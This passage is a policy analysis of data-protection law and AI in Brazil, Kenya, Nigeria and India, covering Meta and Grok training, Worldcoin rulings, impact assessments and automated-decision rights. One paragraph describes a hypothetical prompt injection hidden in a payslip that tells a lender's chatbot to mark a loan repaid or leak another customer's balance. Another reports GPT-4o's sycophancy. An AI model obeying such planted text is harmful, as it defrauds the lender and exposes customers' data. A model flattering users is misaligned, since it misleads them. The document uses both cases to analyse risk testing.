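Meta relied on legitimate interest as its only legal ground, but photographs, videos and posts can contain sensitive data that reveals someone's religion, politics or sex life. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota 004.2024. Decisao da ANPD sobre IA generativa* (2024) quotes Wimmer's finding of "strong indications" that legitimate interest did not cover the training, because of either the sensitive data or users' legitimate expectations. Users had shared pictures with family and friends, often years earlier, and could not have expected Meta to train a model on them.

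**Transparency.** Brazilians could learn of the change only by looking at Meta's privacy pages. People without accounts, who might appear in other people's photographs, were even less likely to hear of it.

Europeans could reach the form for objecting to AI training in three clicks, while Brazilians needed eight steps to object, which Lima and Augustini list for Instagram. A user had to open the menu in her profile, scroll to "About", open the privacy policy, find a second menu, choose "other policies and articles", scroll to a text on generative AI, find the link to the right to object, and fill in a form explaining why she objected.

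The LGPD requires any processing of children's data to serve their best interests. Meta's policy did not explain how the training would benefit children and included no measures to reduce the risks.

The second and third points were the easiest to defend, because Meta had already shown in Europe that it could send notices and offer a shorter route. The evidence for the point about children was also strong, though commentators disagree about what it requires. Lima and Augustini read the vote as requiring a parent's specific consent, while the Future of Privacy Forum reads it as still allowing legitimate interest if the company documents how it weighed the child's best interests. The Forum's reading fits better with a general statement the ANPD issued in 2023, which allows any of the law's grounds for children's data as long as their best interests prevail.

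The argument about sensitive data has the broadest consequences and is the least settled. If every photograph that might reveal a religion is sensitive, legitimate interest could never cover a large collection of social media posts, however good the notice and the opt-out. The LGPD allows a narrower reading, because Article 11 extends the strict rules to processing that reveals sensitive data and could harm the person. Meta could argue that training on a wedding photograph does not reveal the couple's religion to anyone, while a regulator could reply that the model might later repeat the caption. The outcome would depend on tests of the model as well as on its training data.

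### How the ANPD lifted the suspension

Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. On 10 July the board upheld the suspension because Meta had proposed safeguards without giving dates for them or evidence that they were working. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Upheld preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*, the board gave Meta five more working days to certify that it had stopped. Meta had argued that confirming a full stop by the original deadline was technically unfeasible.

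A week later, Meta switched off the generative AI features it already offered in Brazil, including a tool for making stickers in WhatsApp. The order had not required this, because it covered training and not the use of finished models. Brazilians lost some AI tools for a time, but the models behind them did not change.

On 30 August the ANPD accepted a compliance plan and lifted the suspension for adults' data. Under the plan described by the Future of Privacy Forum and Digital Policy Alert, Meta would:

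- notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before the new processing began;
- explain the training more precisely in its privacy notice and in banners;
- give users and non-users a link to an objection form that took fewer clicks;
- pseudonymize data before the main training, which means replacing details that identify people, and guard against attempts to identify them again.

The ban on using the data of people under 18 stayed in place. Meta began notifying users on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Following data protection authority's demand, Meta will inform users* (2024), so training on the newly announced terms could not begin before early October. Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in Brazil that month.

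These terms dealt with transparency and the right to object, but left the problem of sensitive data largely unresolved. A photograph of a religious ceremony remains sensitive data even with an easier objection form, and pseudonymization reduces the risk without providing a legal ground. The decision is easier to understand as a judgment about urgency. A preventive measure requires a risk of serious or irreparable harm, and the ANPD concluded that the plan had removed that risk. It expressly left the legality of the training to the ongoing inspection.

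Fortune (2024) quoted one critic of the order, Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute of Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, who said that the ANPD had punished Meta for being the only large technology company to announce such training clearly and in advance. He expected other companies to be less open now. He is right that a regulator can act much more easily against a published policy than against scraping that nobody has noticed. Still, it would be odd to excuse a company from informing its users because its competitors don't inform theirs, and Meta had already given Europeans the notice that Brazilians lacked. In the same article, Hye Jung Han of Human Rights Watch welcomed the order as protection for children whose photographs could otherwise end up in tools used to harm them.

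The inspection was still open in 2025, when Idec and the children's rights group Instituto Alana were asking to take part. In response, ANPD (2025) proposed general rules under which an outside organization would normally make one submission and see only the public documents. The agency's *3º Relatório de Ciclo de Monitoramento* (Mendes, Mendonça and colleagues, 2025) lists Meta's case among 35 inspections opened in the two years to June 2025, but not among the three proceedings opened in that period that could lead to sanctions. The agency's staff proposed AI as one of four enforcement priorities for 2026 and 2027 (ANPD, 2025), but the agency is slow to finish cases. In November 2026, *Coronel Ortunho se despede da ANPD* (Queiroz, 2026) reported that 78% of the agency's sanction proceedings were unfinished.

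The delay matters because any training on this data is becoming harder to undo. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the decision lifting the suspension did not establish whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' public posts before July 2024, or what would happen to that data if it had. European law may also influence the outcome. In urgent proceedings in May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adults in Europe and accepted that legitimate interest could be a legal basis for doing so.

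### X's posts and the training of Grok

The ANPD had been examining X's use of posts to train Grok since July 2024, in a separate inspection. In October, Ferreira (2024) reported that the agency would summon X's representatives to explain new terms, effective 15 November, that allowed training on users' posts.

In December 2024 the ANPD ordered X to stop using the data of users under 18 within five days and to disable the data-sharing option for them, according to MLex's *Brazil's ANPD orders X to stop processing minors' data* (2024). It did not suspend X's training as a whole. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued ANPD supervisory decision requiring Meta to suspend processing of personal data*, whose title mistakenly names Meta instead of X, lists the remaining demands. X had to delete the phrase "for any purpose" from its terms and explain whether its balancing test and impact assessment applied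 to Brazil, since both documents referred only to the European Union, the neighboring EFTA countries and the United Kingdom.

That last demand shows how a foreign developer may treat these laws. X had written the analysis that legitimate interest requires, but for European regulators. A balancing test should consider the people whose data the company uses, and Brazilians may expect different things of a social network than Germans do, or face different harms if their posts leak.

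By the end of 2024 the ANPD had reached a similar interim position on both companies. They could train on adults' data, but not minors' data, while the inspections continued. Mendes and colleagues attribute the interruption for minors to these preventive measures. The restriction is real, but it probably misses some children's data. A network records the age a user enters at sign-up, and some children lie about it. Many pictures of children also come from their parents' accounts. Lima and Augustini raise this as a particular risk in Brazil, and an order limited to *users* under 18, like the one against X, does not obviously cover those pictures.

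### India's framework for sharing training data

India has no legitimate interest ground, so its developers have difficulty using data that is not public. A hospital may hold a million X-rays that would improve a diagnostic model, but it cannot simply hand them to a company. In October 2026 the IT ministry launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) presents it as a way to share training data while protecting privacy.

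DEPA began in 2020 as a system that let individuals share their own records, for example by having a bank send them to a lender. The version for training models deals with whole datasets. In the design by iSPIRT, an Indian technology think tank, a hospital and a developer first sign an electronic contract that fixes what the developer may do. The hospital then removes identifying details and places the data in a "confidential clean room", a computing environment that neither side can look into. The developer sends its training program there, and only the trained model comes out.

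A model that leaves the room could still have memorized a patient's details, so the design also provides for differential privacy. This technique limits how much any one person can affect the result, usually by adding random noise during training. Let *D* be the dataset with one patient's records and *D′* the same dataset without them. For any set *S* of possible trained models, a training method *M* has to satisfy

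P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget and δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including the patient makes any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. If ε is 8, including the patient could make an outcome up to nearly 3,000 times as likely. That is a very weak guarantee, though actual leaks may be much rarer than it allows. The formula quantifies the comparison that the EDPB's 2026 draft describes in words.

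DEPA does not itself supply a legal ground for training. Unless the data is truly anonymous, the hospital still needs consent or an exemption before it can let anyone train on patients' records. The framework can limit what a model retains about each patient by adding noise, but this usually makes the model less accurate and can obscure rare diseases. It also does not help with the landlord in the scraped post, since a clean room is useful only when someone holds the data and agrees to share it.

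### What a change of legal ground does to a model

A legal ground affects a model mainly by changing what goes into the training set, so its clearest effect is on what information about people the model can produce. If the only page with a woman's phone number is her own profile, and she opts out before training, the model will probably never produce the number. If a senator opts out, the model will still be able to produce a great deal of information about her from news reports and other people's posts. Opting out also does not affect a photograph that a user uploads later.

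Larger exclusions could change what a model knows about a country. A chatbot trained without Brazilian posts might misunderstand new slang or know less about life outside the big cities. This drawback of requiring consent from everyone is real but easy to exaggerate. In the documentation for Llama 3, released in April 2024, Meta stated that the training data included no Meta user data. Llama 3.1, the next version, officially supported Portuguese and came out during the ANPD's suspension. Meta had collected its main training data up to the end of 2023, so the order came too late to affect that part of the training.

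The legal ground for training has a much weaker effect on how a model acts. Whether a chatbot flatters its users, refuses to give dangerous instructions or expresses uncertainty depends mostly on the later stages of training and on the software around the model. If Meta had obtained valid consent from all 102 million Brazilian users and trained on the same posts, the model would behave just as it would have without their consent.

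Users' conversations and ratings are a partial exception, because developers use them in the later stages of training, which shape the model's behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering, and it partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A ruling that OpenAI lacked a legal ground for using those ratings would have removed one cause of the flattery, but only by accident. People like to hear that they are right, so ratings given with full consent could have taught the model the same habit.

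A regulator can influence a model's behavior more directly through the safeguards in a legitimate interest analysis, because it can refuse to accept the balance of interests until the company adds a filter or tests what the model reveals. In practice, the ANPD has used these safeguards mostly to protect data. Meta's plan included pseudonymization and security measures, which limit what a model learns or reveals about individuals but do little to change how it treats them.

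Another weakness of a balancing test done before training is that it can cover only the uses the company foresees. When the ANPD inspected X, the company said that it had measures against inappropriate answers and hostile users, and that its safety team considered the general risks minimal. Those measures covered only text, because Grok could not yet generate video or audio at the time. By January 2026 people were using Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women and children, and the ANPD's staff concluded that X had possibly underestimated the risks. To account for such uses, X would have had to repeat the analysis when it gave Grok new ways to produce images.

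## Impact assessments before a system is used

An impact assessment is meant to catch such problems before they hurt anyone. The controller describes a planned use of personal data, works out how it could harm people and explains how it will prevent that harm. Privacy regulators borrowed the idea from environmental law, which requires a company to study how a dam will affect a river before building the dam. An impact assessment covers the whole operation, including how a system will affect people once it is running, so it is broader than a balancing test, which supports one legal ground.

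### A Nairobi lender writes an assessment

Suppose a digital lender in Nairobi wants a chatbot to answer borrowers' questions about balances, due dates and penalties, in English and Swahili. It rents a model from an American developer, sends each question to the developer's servers with details of the borrower's account, and shows the answer in its app.

The lender first has to decide whether it needs an assessment. Section 31 of Kenya's Data Protection Act requires one for processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and regulation 49 of the 2021 regulations lists operations that count as high-risk. The list includes biometric processing, as IAPP's *Worldcoin case a watershed moment for data protection in Kenya* notes, along with large-scale processing and innovative uses of new technology. A chatbot that reads thousands of loan accounts probably counts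 as high-risk because of its scale and novelty.

The lender then describes which data the system uses, where the data go and how long anyone keeps them. To do this, someone at the lender has to read the developer's contract, and may discover that the developer stores conversations for thirty days or trains later models on them unless the customer objects. The lender may also realize that borrowers will tell the chatbot more than it wants to know. A man who explains a late payment by writing that his daughter is in hospital has revealed family details and information about her health. Under Kenya's act, both are sensitive, and sensitive data can leave the country only with consent and appropriate safeguards.

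Next, the lender has to justify its use of each kind of data. To answer a question about a due date, the model needs the date and perhaps the balance. It doesn't need the borrower's ID number or her full repayment history, and software can remove those before the question leaves Kenya. The lender should also ask whether it needs a language model for this, since a button in the app could display the balance just as well.

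The relevant risks are those to borrowers, not to the lender's business. Conversations could leak, or the developer could keep them too long. The lender's staff might also be tempted to use them for profiling, because a borrower who asks about penalties three times in a week is probably short of money, and that information would be useful for credit scoring. The lender has to match each risk with a safeguard. It could replace names with codes, negotiate a contract that forbids training on the conversations, delete them after a month and keep them away from the credit-scoring team.

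If a high risk remains, the lender must consult the Data Commissioner before it starts processing. The act also requires controllers to submit assessment reports sixty days before processing begins. It does not require the lender to consult borrowers, though a few conversations with them would probably improve the report. Someone at the lender signs off on the report, and the lender is responsible for its contents.

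### What the lender learns only by testing the chatbot

The lender could complete all these steps without asking the chatbot a single question. An experienced assessor might guess some of the ways it could misbehave, but she wouldn't know how often it would do so, so she couldn't judge whether a safeguard is good enough.

One danger is that the chatbot makes a false promise, such as telling a borrower that paying half by Friday will stop the penalties when the lender has no such policy. In a similar case in 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, though the tribunal relied on the law of negligent misrepresentation, not data protection law.

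To estimate how often the chatbot makes false promises, the lender's staff could ask it 200 typical questions and check each answer against the loan terms. Even if they found no false promises, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at a 95% confidence level. With 40,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean about 600 misled borrowers a month.

Staff could then repeat the 200 questions in Swahili. Suppose they find 4 wrong answers in English (2%) and 18 in Swahili (9%). Chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Staff could not have found it by reading the developer's contract or the description of data flows. The developer's published test scores may not help much either, because borrowers in Nairobi often mix Swahili with English and with Sheng, the city's slang.

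A borrower could also manipulate the chatbot with a crafted prompt, such as a line of white text in an uploaded payslip that instructs the model to treat his loan as repaid or to show him another customer's balance. The written assessment helps because it records what the chatbot can access. If the software gives the model only one borrower's account at a time, the prompt cannot expose anyone else's. But the lender can find out whether such a prompt would make the model confirm a repayment only by having someone test it.

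Test results also go out of date. Regulation 49 covers changes that may increase the risk to people, so a new model could require a new assessment. But the developer may replace the model without the lender noticing, and some developers update their models more than once every sixty days.

### How the duty differs in Brazil, Nigeria, Kenya and India

Kenya's act does not expressly require the lender to run any of these tests. Nigeria's rules come closer to requiring them. India's duty applies to far fewer companies.

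| | Who must write an assessment | Who receives it | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | A controller, when the ANPD demands it | The ANPD | Not required, but the ANPD can ask public bodies to publish theirs |
| Nigeria | Controllers in fifteen broadly defined situations | The commission, before processing starts | Not required |
| Kenya | Controllers and processors, for high-risk processing | The Data Commissioner, sixty days before processing | Not required |
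| India, from May 2027 | Only "significant data fiduciaries", once a year | The Data Protection Board, which receives the main findings | Not required |

Brazil has the weakest duty to assess a system before launch. Article 38 of the LGPD lets the ANPD order a controller to prepare an impact report, and article 10 lets it ask for one when a company relies on legitimate interest. The ANPD advises controllers to write the report before they begin any high-risk processing, but the law does not clearly penalize a company that waits until the agency asks. By then the product already has users and revenue, which makes it harder for the company to conclude that the product shouldn't exist.

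#### Nigeria's requirements for AI

The fifteen situations come from NDPC's *General Application and Implementation Directive (GAID) 2025* (2025), the detailed rules under Nigeria's act. They include profiling, automated decisions and financial services on digital devices, but also e-commerce and hospitality, so even a small hotel that takes bookings may have to file. An officer accredited by the commission must sign the assessment. If a firm neglects its assessment, the commission can restrict the platforms it uses to deal with the public. According to IAPP's *From principles to practice*, firms that cannot reduce the risks must consult the commission before going ahead.

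Article 43 adds duties for anyone who uses AI to process personal data. They have to:

- assess "disparate outcomes" and the vulnerability of the people affected;
- consider testing the system in a low-risk environment, for long enough to observe significant outcomes;
- modify and retest the system until the results are satisfactory, or discard it if the risk to privacy cannot be reduced;
- keep monitoring the system after launch.

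If the Nairobi lender opened a branch in Lagos, it would therefore struggle to defend a chatbot it had never tested. The directive lists financial difficulty and a lack of digital literacy among the signs of vulnerability, and many of the lender's customers would have both. Article 42 also applies the term "disparate outcome" to any outcome "adversely different from the original expectation of the processing", which is broader than the usual meaning of unequal results for different groups, such as the gap between English and Swahili. A false promise about penalties could well fit this description. If the commission investigates, such an outcome can make the firm liable for breaching its duty of care.

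The rules are less demanding in practice than they first appear. Article 43 doesn't define "satisfactory", and the only reason it mentions for discarding a system is risk to privacy. The assessment template attached to the directive was plainly designed for databases. A firm uses it to rate the likelihood of harm as remote, possible or probable, mostly according to how easily someone could get at the data. A chatbot that misled one in ten borrowers but leaked no data might be rated a remote risk. The template has a section on disparate outcomes, but its examples are security cameras and a health survey that stigmatizes poor people. The template also marks the use of a test environment as optional.

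Before borrowers install an app, the firm must tell them that it has conducted an assessment and that the software is unlikely to compromise their privacy, but it does not have to show them the assessment.

#### India's significant data fiduciaries

Most companies in India will not have to write an impact assessment, because the duty covers only significant data fiduciaries. The government designates these using criteria such as the amount and sensitivity of the data they process and the risk to people's rights or to elections. A company whose chatbot has a hundred million Indian users could easily meet these criteria, but a mid-sized lender that rents the same model might not.

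Timing is another weakness. A company must complete an assessment and an audit once every twelve months, starting from the date the government names it, according to the official wording reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Rule 13. Additional obligations of Significant Data Fiduciary*. A company named in May 2027 could therefore wait until the spring of 2028 to assess a product that had been on the market for years. The IT ministry has proposed to start naming companies earlier, according to Mondaq's *MeitY plans to cut short DPDP compliance timeline*.

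Rule 13 also obliges these companies to use due diligence to verify that their algorithmic software is unlikely to pose a risk to the rights of the people whose data it processes. This duty is narrower than verifying the safety of algorithmic tools, which is how The Tribune's *Govt notifies digital personal data protection rules* describes it. People's rights under the act include access, correction, deletion and a way to complain, and worse answers in Hindi than in English would not obviously interfere with any of them. The rule also lists what the software does with personal data, which includes hosting, displaying, modifying and sharing them, but not generating new statements about people. The Board could read "modification" or "display" broadly enough to cover a chatbot's answers, and it would have good reason to, since otherwise the rule would not cover most of what is new about generative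 AI.

### Worldcoin and the missing assessment in Kenya

The most important court test of the duty in these countries concerned Worldcoin, an identity project now called World. The project uses a metal sphere called the Orb to photograph people's eyes and turn the pattern of each iris into a code, which is supposed to prove that an online account belongs to a unique human. People received cryptocurrency in return for a scan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded the project, and a company called Tools for Humanity runs much of it.

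Scanning in Kenya began as early as 31 May 2021, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*. Kenya's regulator, the ODPC, noticed only in March 2022. The High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025) records that Tools for Humanity told the ODPC the project was in a "field test or machine learning phase", and that the company's lawyers sent an impact assessment on 17 June 2022, about a year after the scanning had started.

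Six days later the ODPC objected that the contracts between the companies were unclear and that the company had not defined its legitimate interest. It also doubted that people had validly consented to the transfer of their data abroad. It told Tools for Humanity to restrict processing for sixty days or until the company could show a clear legal ground. The company replied in July that it had stopped the scans, but it kept its app running and called the delay disproportionate. On 14 September its lawyers wrote that it would go ahead with processing sensitive data. The ODPC's certificate registering the company's German affiliate as a data controller is dated the next day.

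The ODPC wrote again on 30 May 2023, this time ordering the companies to stop collecting sensitive data immediately and to prove within fourteen days that people had consented. Worldcoin launched publicly two months later, and CIPIT reports that more than 350,000 Kenyans signed up within a week.

The government stepped in only then. In early August it suspended all of Worldcoin's operations, and the commissioner's office said that paying for scans "borders on inducement", according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). The ODPC cancelled the companies' registrations on 5 September. It also issued a 34-page determination that they had broken the law, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023). The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data*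 reports that the director of public prosecutions closed the criminal inquiry without further police action.

Five civil society groups, led by the Katiba Institute, had meanwhile gone to the High Court. The companies argued that the groups should have complained to the ODPC first. Justice Roselyne Aburili disagreed, because the act allows only people whose own data is affected to file a complaint, which ruled out the groups. Organizations in Kenya can therefore go directly to court over a missing assessment, without first finding someone whose data was affected.

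#### The judgment of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 Aburili ruled for the groups on most points. She found that the companies had failed to carry out the assessment that section 31 requires, even though they pointed to the document they had filed in June 2022 and updated in September 2023. She did not analyze that document in her judgment, but accepted the ODPC's account that the companies had never produced an assessment the regulator considered adequate. In effect, an assessment that the ODPC has rejected counts as no assessment. This gives the regulator considerable power over a developer, but other developers learn little from it about what an adequate assessment contains.

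The ODPC's objections, as the judgment describes them, were all about legal grounds, contracts, consent and transfers. They did not address how the Orb's software behaved, such as how often it mistook one person for another.

The court also rejected the consent Worldcoin obtained. People had received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50), which Aburili wrote could be an "irresistible incentive" for vulnerable people who knew little about their rights. Local agents had sometimes installed the app and accepted the terms for users, and the companies had relied on one consent for several uses. IAPP adds that the privacy notice was in English, the main language of fewer than 4% of Kenyans. Many more read English as a second language, so that figure exaggerates the problem, but a notice in Swahili would have been easy to provide.

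It is less clear whether paying for consent is always unlawful. Aburili's reasoning relied on poverty and poor information as well as on the money, so a company might hope to fix the problem with a better explanation. Her order is stricter, because it bars Worldcoin from using any consent induced by its cryptocurrency, however well people understand the deal. A general ban on payment would be hard to justify, because researchers routinely pay volunteers, and people who record sentences for a speech model are doing work that deserves a wage. An iris scan involves almost no work, so the payment is for giving up something a person can never change, which is a better reason for suspicion than the money alone.

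The court prohibited further collection or processing of Kenyans' biometric data without an adequate assessment or with consent obtained through the tokens. It also quashed the decision to collect the data and ordered the companies to erase the data they held within seven days, under the ODPC's supervision. The court made no specific order about any recognition model that the companies may have trained on the scans.

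#### Whether Worldcoin deleted the data

Confirmation of the deletion took more than eight months. In May 2025 the commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, told a parliamentary committee that her office was working with Worldcoin on the deletion, according to The Standard's *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reported that the ODPC stated in a public notice dated 20 January 2026 that the project had complied fully with the directives to delete the data.

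According to TV47 Digital's *Worldcoin deletes biometric data collected from Kenyans in 2023*, the ODPC said it had overseen the deletion but did not disclose how many people or how much data were involved. Without those figures, outsiders cannot compare the deletion with the 350,000 sign-ups. The Katiba Institute, which had brought the case, still welcomed the outcome.

The judgment continued a line of Kenyan cases about the government's own projects. In 2021 the High Court had quashed the rollout of the Huduma Namba identity card because the state had not carried out an assessment. *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* describes how a court later paused the card's successor for the same reason. The government eventually resumed issuing the new card. A missing assessment is an attractive ground for claimants because a judge can rule on it without understanding the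 technology.

### Worldcoin in five other countries

Regulators elsewhere intervened against the same product, mostly because of the payment:

| | Date | What the regulator did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | January 2025 | The ANPD prohibited payment for iris scans | Payment could prevent people from consenting freely |
| Indonesia | May 2025 | The communications ministry suspended the project's registrations | Irregularities in the local operators' registration |
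| Colombia | October 2025 | The data protection authority ordered the project to close permanently and delete sensitive data | Invalid consent |
| Philippines | October 2025 | The National Privacy Commission ordered it to stop processing personal data | Payment had undermined consent |
| Thailand | November 2025 | The data protection regulator ordered it to stop scanning and delete 1.2 million people's iris data | Scans in exchange for cryptocurrency |

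Brazil's order was the narrowest. Worldcoin could still scan people who agreed to it without payment, but the company suspended its scans, which suggests that few people would have agreed. Colombia and Thailand went furthest, ordering Worldcoin to stop scanning and delete the data. Indonesia achieved a similar practical result through business registration, which has little to do with privacy.

Kenya was the only one of the six countries where a missing assessment was central to the outcome. Regulators in the others had a simpler, more obvious objection, that a poor person may find it hard to refuse fifty dollars. Regulators have no such obvious objection to a free chatbot, so the assessment matters more there.

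### Firms that grade themselves

The best argument for impact assessments is that they create a record and make someone answerable for it. In Kenya, an assessment gave the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner specific statements to challenge thirteen months before Worldcoin's public launch, and three years later its objections helped to decide the case. In Nigeria, an officer who signs a careless assessment presumably risks losing the data protection commission's accreditation.

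But the assessment did not prevent the harm in Kenya. The ODPC objected to it, and the company carried on and scanned hundreds of thousands of people. The assessment became useful mainly once a court was willing to enforce the duty.

The main objection is that firms grade themselves. Under Nigeria's template, a firm rates its own information from 1 to 10, chooses how severe the possible harm is, and marks one of three boxes: go ahead, modify or stop. A firm that has already paid for a chatbot has a reason to choose "go ahead". X, for example, considered Grok's general risks minimal. A regulator could correct inflated grades by reading the assessments closely, but a commission that requires filings from hotels and online shops as well as AI companies will struggle to do so.

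Britain's Information Commissioner's Office is a rare example of a regulator that has reviewed an AI impact assessment. In October 2023 it provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI, a chatbot in the Snapchat app, particularly for teenagers. Snap wrote a more thorough assessment, and in May 2024 the regulator closed the case without ordering any change to the chatbot, saying that Snap had shown appropriate safeguards. The regulator's pressure clearly improved the assessment, but it is harder to tell whether it improved the answers teenagers received, because a better assessment can simply describe the same chatbot more carefully.

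Research has not settled the question. Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, reviewed 45 studies of how organizations use privacy assessments in general, not only for AI. Only four were quantitative, and the reviewers found weaknesses in the methods of the qualitative ones. Secrecy is probably part of the reason, because as long as companies don't have to publish their assessments, researchers can't easily compare what a company predicted with what its system later did.

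Such a comparison would also answer much of the objection about self-grading, because a firm's low estimate of risk does less damage if someone can later hold the firm to it. Nigeria's rule on outcomes that differ from the original expectation is a step toward this. But accountability of this kind also gives firms a reason not to look too closely. If the Nairobi lender records a 9% error rate in Swahili and launches the chatbot anyway, a borrower who complains could use that record as evidence. The lender can avoid creating the record by not running the test, which Kenya's act does not clearly oblige it to run.

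## Rights against automated decisions

Of all the rights in these laws, the right against automated decisions comes closest to regulating what an AI system does to people, rather than what data goes into it. Section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act gives people a right not to be subject to decisions a system makes on its own, and Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa have similar provisions. If the Nairobi lender went beyond a chatbot and let a model accept or refuse loan applications by itself, an applicant who never saw the lender's impact assessment might still be able to challenge the model's decision.

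### When the right applies

In Kenya, the right under section 35 covers only automated decisions, which the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines as those made without "any meaningful human involvement". A company therefore cannot avoid section 35 by having an employee click "confirm". Under the guidance, someone with the authority to reverse or modify a contested decision should consider the case.

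In Kenya and Nigeria, the decision must also have a legal effect, such as ending a contract, or affect the person to a similar degree. The Kenyan guidance lists decisions on credit, jobs, insurance, housing, health care, education and public services. Brazil's threshold is lower. Under article 20 of the LGPD, a decision only has to affect the person's interests, and the article names decisions that define someone's professional, consumer or credit profile.

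Most of the laws make exceptions, the most important of which is for contracts. A lender can argue that it needs an automated decision to enter into a loan contract, particularly if it offers tiny loans within seconds and could not afford to pay anyone to read the applications. In Kenya, however, the exception lifts only the general prohibition. The lender still has to tell the applicant in writing that software made the decision, and reconsider it if she asks.

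| | What a person can demand | Exceptions | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, art. 20 | Review, and information about the criteria | None, but trade secrets limit the information | Not guaranteed |
| Nigeria, s. 37 | Not to be subject to the decision; to contest it | Contract, written law, consent | Yes |
| Kenya, s. 35 | Not to be subject to the decision; written notice; reconsideration or a new decision | Contract, law, consent | Yes, for a new decision |
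| South Africa, s. 71 | Not to be subject to a decision based on a profile | Contract, law or code of conduct | Not expressly |
| India | No equivalent right | | |

In South Africa, a company that relies on the contract exception must have either granted the person's request or protected her interests, for instance by giving her a chance to respond and enough information about the underlying logic to do so. India's act requires only that companies keep data accurate and complete if they are likely to use it for a decision about someone. From May 2027, an applicant in Delhi could have a bank correct a wrong income figure, but she could not make it reconsider a refusal based on correct figures.

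Brazil's 2018 data protection law, the LGPD, provided for review of automated decisions "by a natural person", but a provisional measure deleted those words that December, before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore the guarantee in 2019. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it, arguing that it would make many startups' business models unworkable and interfere with credit analysis, and Congress let the veto stand.

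A Brazilian bank can argue that the law allows a second program to review the first one's decision to refuse a customer. The second review could help if the customer has corrected a mistake in her data. If the data was right and the model misjudged her, running the same model again will produce the same refusal.

### Brazilian rulings on drivers and credit scores

The leading Brazilian ruling on article 20 concerns a driver who sued to get his profile back after a ride-hailing app removed him for breaching its rules of conduct. The Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ), the highest court for questions of federal law, decided the case, Special Appeal 2.135.783, on 18 June 2024.

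Justice Nancy Andrighi treated the information behind a driver's removal from an app as personal data and accepted that drivers can demand review of automated decisions that define their professional profile. The app has to tell a driver why it suspended him and let him defend himself, but if the alleged conduct is serious enough, it may suspend him first and hear him afterwards. In this case, the app had considered the driver's explanation and still found a breach, and the court left the removal in place.

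Lower courts have since used the ruling mostly to check whether the app followed a fair procedure. In one case, an appeals court reversed a driver's victory because the app had warned him about his cancellation rate and reviewed the deactivation afterwards. The Minas Gerais appeals court, TJMG, accepted Uber's own system records as proof of a driver's misconduct, reasoning that the driver's whole relationship with Uber takes place in the app.

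It is understandable for a reviewer to read only the records, since there may be no other evidence, but this weakens the review. If a passenger lied or a face-matching program confused two drivers, the records already contain the mistake, and the reviewer is likely to repeat it.

In 2014, before the LGPD existed, Brazil's STJ ruled on a consumer's suit against Boa Vista, a credit bureau that had scored him without his consent. It held that scoring is lawful without consent and that a bureau may keep its formula secret. But the bureau must disclose, on request, which personal information it used and where it came from. Consumers can win damages if a bureau uses sensitive or excessive information, or if they are refused credit because of wrong or outdated data, but not merely because their score is low.

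Damages may be hard to get even when a company mishandles data. After a database made non-sensitive personal data available without consent, the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (2025) required the person affected to prove actual harm, although it has presumed harm in other rulings. Neither the driver's case nor the scoring case led to an order to change a model.

### Kenyan lenders and the missing Nigerian case

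Kenya's regulator has decided many complaints against digital lenders, but they mostly concern how lenders obtained and used data, not how they chose borrowers. MZIZI Africa's *Brian Mwalimu Volisi vs. Fin Kenya* summarizes a complaint by a man whose details Fin Kenya had used to process a loan without his consent. In January 2024 the regulator ordered the lender to pay 750,000 shillings (about $5,000). In December 2023, according to MZIZI Africa's *Ruphus Muita vs. Risine Credit Ltd & Wakanda Credit Ltd*, the regulator ordered the two companies behind the KashWay lending platform to pay 50,000 shillings each for violating a complainant's rights.

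Some complainants had never asked for a loan. *Digital lender fined KES 500,000 for unlawful contact in loan recovery dispute* (Murimi, 2024) describes a woman whom Zerox Technology kept contacting about a default that was not hers. The company had to pay her 500,000 shillings. Another lender, Whitepath, listed someone as a guarantor without consent. The regulator fined Whitepath and ordered it to erase the person's data and prove it had done so, Today Africa reported. *Lenders Risk Paying Compensation for Sharing Clients’ Financial Data Without Consent* (Kenyans.co.ke) describes a third lender, which did not respond to the regulator and had to pay 200,000 shillings for disclosing a complainant's financial data without a legal ground.

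None of these decisions appears to rest on section 35. One likely reason is that people know when a debt collector is harassing them, while a rejected applicant sees only a message that she does not qualify. Data Privacy Brasil (2026) raised this problem in comments on a guide for Brazilian users of AI. The guide assumed that people would recognize an automated decision when a digital bank refused them credit or a job platform turned them down, but it is often not obvious that such a decision was automated. Kenya's act in principle addresses this by requiring written notice. If the regulator checked whether lenders send these notices, complaints under section 35 might follow.

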